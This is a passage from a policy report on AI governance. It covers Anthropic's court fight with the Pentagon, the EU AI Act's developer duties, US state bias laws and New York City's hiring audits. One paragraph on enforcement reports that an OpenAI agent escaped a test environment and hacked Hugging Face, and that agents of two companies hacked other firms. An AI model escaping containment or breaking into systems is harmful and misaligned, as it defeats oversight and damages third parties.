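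On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

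### Do safeguards work when the government is the customer?

The dispute also showed that Anthropic had little control over its model once the military had it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the ban on mass surveillance was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce the ban by technical means or shut down a model already in use. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

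Training gives a developer more influence, because the model's refusals apply wherever it runs. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. But a model can refuse surveillance only if it can recognise it. A request to summarise 500 messages may look the same whether an analyst has a warrant for one suspect or is working through a whole city's messages in batches.

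The government can also switch to another supplier, or an agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time of the break. A contractual limit may still help if an official cites it when refusing an order, or if a breach becomes public and the company withholds its next model. Both require people inside the government to notice the breach and be willing to act.

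### Should companies set the limits?

People who support private limits see them as a check on the state. A developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and may recognise a new danger before lawmakers do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, an industry group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a defence against foreign spying into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

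The main objection is that elected governments should decide how to use lawful powers. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of essential military technology should not keep control over its lawful uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned the appeals court of "new red lines". A commander who relies on a model needs to know that the next version will still do the job.

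Anthropic's terms show why private rules are a poor substitute for public ones in protecting civil liberties. The surveillance ban protected only Americans, a limit no legislature chose. A company can also change its terms whenever it likes, and voters cannot remove its directors. But how the government may treat a company that refuses is a separate question. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor without restricting Anthropic's other business.

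### What the law adds

If a developer allows "all lawful uses" of its AI, people are protected only from uses the law prohibits. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. But police can generally read public posts without a warrant, and courts have paid more attention to how officials obtain information than to what they infer from it. Those inferences matter more with AI, which can turn thousands of harmless posts into a detailed profile.

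European data protection law deals with inference more directly. In a 2022 case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly can still count as sensitive. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court can examine the secret and decide what to disclose.

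These rights are weaker against the state. The regulation does not cover national security, and police work comes under a separate directive that allows more exceptions. Article 2 of the AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. An intelligence service that screens a whole population with such a system therefore has none of the duties that the Act places on an employer that screens résumés. The Act still applies if police use the same system against ordinary crime, and a developer that also sells its model to civilians keeps its duties for the model.

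Human rights law partly fills this gap. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to private life, partly because no independent body had authorised it. Bulk interception needs independent authorisation whether an analyst or a language model reads the messages, and regardless of which developer supplied the model.

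## Do legal duties change what developers do?

A law can leave developers' conduct unchanged if it does not require the relevant change, if it has not taken effect, or if companies ignore it because nobody checks compliance. A duty can fairly be called a failure only if it covers the conduct, already applies and has a regulator enforcing it. Few duties that bear on bias in general-purpose AI meet all three conditions yet.

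### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The EU AI Act's duties on model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
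- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Bias is only a small part of these duties. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation for regulators should describe, where applicable, how the developer tried to detect biases in its data. The equivalent annex for downstream companies covers the data's origin and curation but does not mention bias. Article 53 does not expressly require a developer to measure whether its model treats groups differently, or to reduce any gap it finds.

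Article 55 adds duties only for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks the models create. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### Why bias and privacy rarely trigger the heavier duties

The Code of Practice requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four dangers, and discrimination and loss of privacy are not among them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a developer therefore has to address these harms under Article 55 of the EU AI Act only if they meet the Act's general definition of systemic risk. The main obstacle to meeting it is that the definition links systemic risk to advanced capabilities, although lawyers are still unsure whether a risk must meet every part of the definition.

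Two privacy failures show the difference this makes. Models much weaker than today's have memorised home addresses and revealed them to strangers, so a developer could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. A newer risk comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent with access to all of someone's accounts might pass on their financial details along with their medical history when booking a medical appointment. This failure depends on the agent's ability to work across many accounts, so it is more likely to count as systemic, although a leaked address may harm someone just as much.

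Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the definition for confusing whether a risk is systemic with which rules would suit it. They worry that regulators will blame résumé-screening bias on the finished product and so overlook it at the stage where correcting it would work best.

The Act may still cover bias indirectly. Some organisations that use high-risk AI will have to assess its effects on people's rights. To do this they need information from the vendor, which in turn needs information from the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 53's general duty to help downstream companies comply could therefore oblige developers to assess some kinds of bias and pass on the results. No court has tested this reading, and most of the downstream duties it relies on do not apply yet.

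### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce developers' duties. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

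Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 staff for AI safety.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described their contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

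Regulators later asked about safety incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and adds that lawyers dispute the scope of the EU AI Act. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

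Neither Virkkunen nor the Commission's spokesperson included discrimination among the subjects they named. The omission is understandable when a small team is dealing with AI agents that break into other companies' computers, but it means developers have felt little pressure over bias so far.

New reporting channels could change this. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for downstream companies to report problems. A screening vendor whose supplier refused to explain a model's weaknesses could complain that the supplier had broken Article 53, without having to show that bias was a systemic risk.

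### The gap until December 2027

The Act's most direct rules on bias apply to high-risk systems, such as the CV-sorting software listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Vendors of these systems will have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and tell deployers how performance varies between groups. EU lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

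| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Reducing systemic risks (Article 55) | Developers of the most advanced models | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | Companies that supply or use such AI | From December 2026 |
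| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Vendors and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Public bodies and some private companies | From 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Mainly manufacturers | From 2 August 2028 |

Vendors and employers will have none of the high-risk duties during the first 16 months of enforcement against developers. Applicants can still use discrimination and data protection law, but until the high-risk duties apply, vendors lack the clearest legal reason to demand bias results from developers.

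A deployer must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it starts using a high-risk system. The assessment must list the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they could suffer and what the deployer will do if those harms occur. Deployers will have to send the results to a national regulator. The Commission published a draft template in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

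The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover other private employers, so a city council that screened job applicants with AI would have to do an assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same product would not. The quality of the council's assessment would also depend on the information it received. If nobody had tested the model on the applicants' dialect, the council could list dialect bias as a possibility but not say how large it was.

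Companies also make the first decision about whether a system is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose product would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses were feasible.

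### American rules

Colorado came closest in the United States to imposing a broad duty to prevent AI bias. Its 2024 act required yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) recounts how lawmakers delayed its start until June 2026, xAI sued in April and the US Justice Department intervened. The state repealed and replaced the act in May, before companies had to obey it, so its history shows how strongly they opposed the duty but not whether it would have worked.

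The replacement applies from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must document a tool's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it and its known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a tool, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and let people request a human review. The summary lists no duty to test for bias, so a developer that has never measured how its tool treats different groups may have no known bias to document.

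Existing discrimination law still applies. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that developers and deployers can both be liable under it, each in proportion to its fault. This gives a developer some reason to test, because a contract cannot protect it from liability that arises solely from its own actions.

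Developers of general-purpose models may avoid much of this. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids them. The bill also exempts the supplier of a component if a vendor builds it into a decision-making tool without the supplier's actual knowledge. These exemptions resemble the disclaimer that Gebru and colleagues opposed in Europe in 2023, because a developer gains some protection by prohibiting a use and not finding out who ignores the prohibition. A recruiter who pastes résumés into the chatbot might still bring it under the act, since the recruiter intends it for hiring.

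Colorado also plans to enforce the law gently at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Most bias in these models is unintentional, so that focus could leave much of it unaddressed. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the office's promise was not binding and asked for at least another 12 months. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if a correction is possible.

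Other American rules vary in whether they cover bias at all:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Does it cover bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois employment law | In force since January 2026 | Employers | Yes, it prohibits using AI in ways that discriminate |
| California civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | Employers and their agents | Yes, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias |
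| California privacy rules | From January 2027 | Larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data | Partly, through an exception for hiring tools |
| New York State's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | No, it concerns catastrophic harm |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Six AI companies | Undecided |

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses covered by California's privacy rules must let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. A hiring tool can be exempt if it only assesses the ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, so a business that wants the exemption has a reason to test its tool. But the rules apply only where software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement, so they don't cover an employer whose recruiters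 properly review each application.

The White House accord sets procedures through voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies must hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, nobody can say whether the accord will require any company to check for discrimination.

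### What developers report about bias

Leading developers were publishing results from bias tests before the EU's duties applied. A common test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In one item, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with an app, and the model must answer who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text does not include the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. Another version of the item includes the answer, to test whether the model follows the evidence when it contradicts the stereotype.

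The closest comparison comes from reports published shortly before and after the Code of Practice appeared in July 2025. OpenAI reported BBQ results for o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic reported them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. These four reports suggest that the Code neither started nor ended the practice. They are weak evidence about developers in general, because a new duty should have the most effect on companies that previously reported nothing.

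BBQ also measures only part of the problem. A model could answer every question about the grandfather correctly and still score a résumé lower because of the applicant's dialect. None of the laws discussed here would make a developer publish the results of a dialect test, so a developer could comply fully and leave this bias unreported.

A broader measure of openness has not improved either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed their criteria between those editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. But the 2025 edition came out four months after Article 53 began to apply, so a strong early effect on public disclosure should have been visible.

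Training-data summaries offer a more direct test, because Article 53 explicitly requires them. Euractiv reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only cursory information or none. The Commission had no power to fine them during that first year, so these results show how developers respond to a duty without penalties. Virkkunen said the August requests went to developers that had not published the required form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If those companies now publish proper summaries, enforcement will probably be the reason.

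The Act could also be changing what developers do in private. Under the Code, companies send full safety reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, so a developer might have corrected a bias after a question from the AI Office without any public record. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

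### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has more experience enforcing a duty aimed directly at AI bias, although the duty falls on employers. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

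The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. That is below the regulators' usual warning level of 0.8, but the employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool. The law relies on publicity and the risk of a discrimination suit to get employers to correct bias. It does not require tests for bias by age or disability.

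For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

That figure can't be read as a compliance rate, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their own hiring, and they don't have to publish that decision. The share of the 391 employers that broke the law by not publishing an audit could be anywhere from zero, if only the 18 that published one used covered tools, to about 95%, if all 391 did. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking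 the law from one that the law does not cover.

Enforcement was also weak. The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but a New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach the department. Job applicants were also unlikely to complain if they did not know that software had assessed them.

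The penalties could have been substantial. An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts separately. Using one for a year could therefore cost up to:

$500 + (364 × $1,500) = $546,500

A large fine deters few companies if they think nobody will impose it.

Local Law 144 has therefore produced few public audits, and its narrow scope and poor enforcement are both likely reasons. Its results are weak evidence of how employers would respond to a broader duty with regular inspections. They also cannot show whether published audits make hiring fairer, because so few employers published one.

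Unlike the city department, the AI Office can demand documents and test a model without waiting for a complaint. But the AI Act has a similar weakness, because developers make the first decision about whether hiring bias counts as a systemic risk, just as New York's employers decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. Developers must at least record their reasons, so the AI Office can check their decision, whereas New York's employers could keep theirs private.
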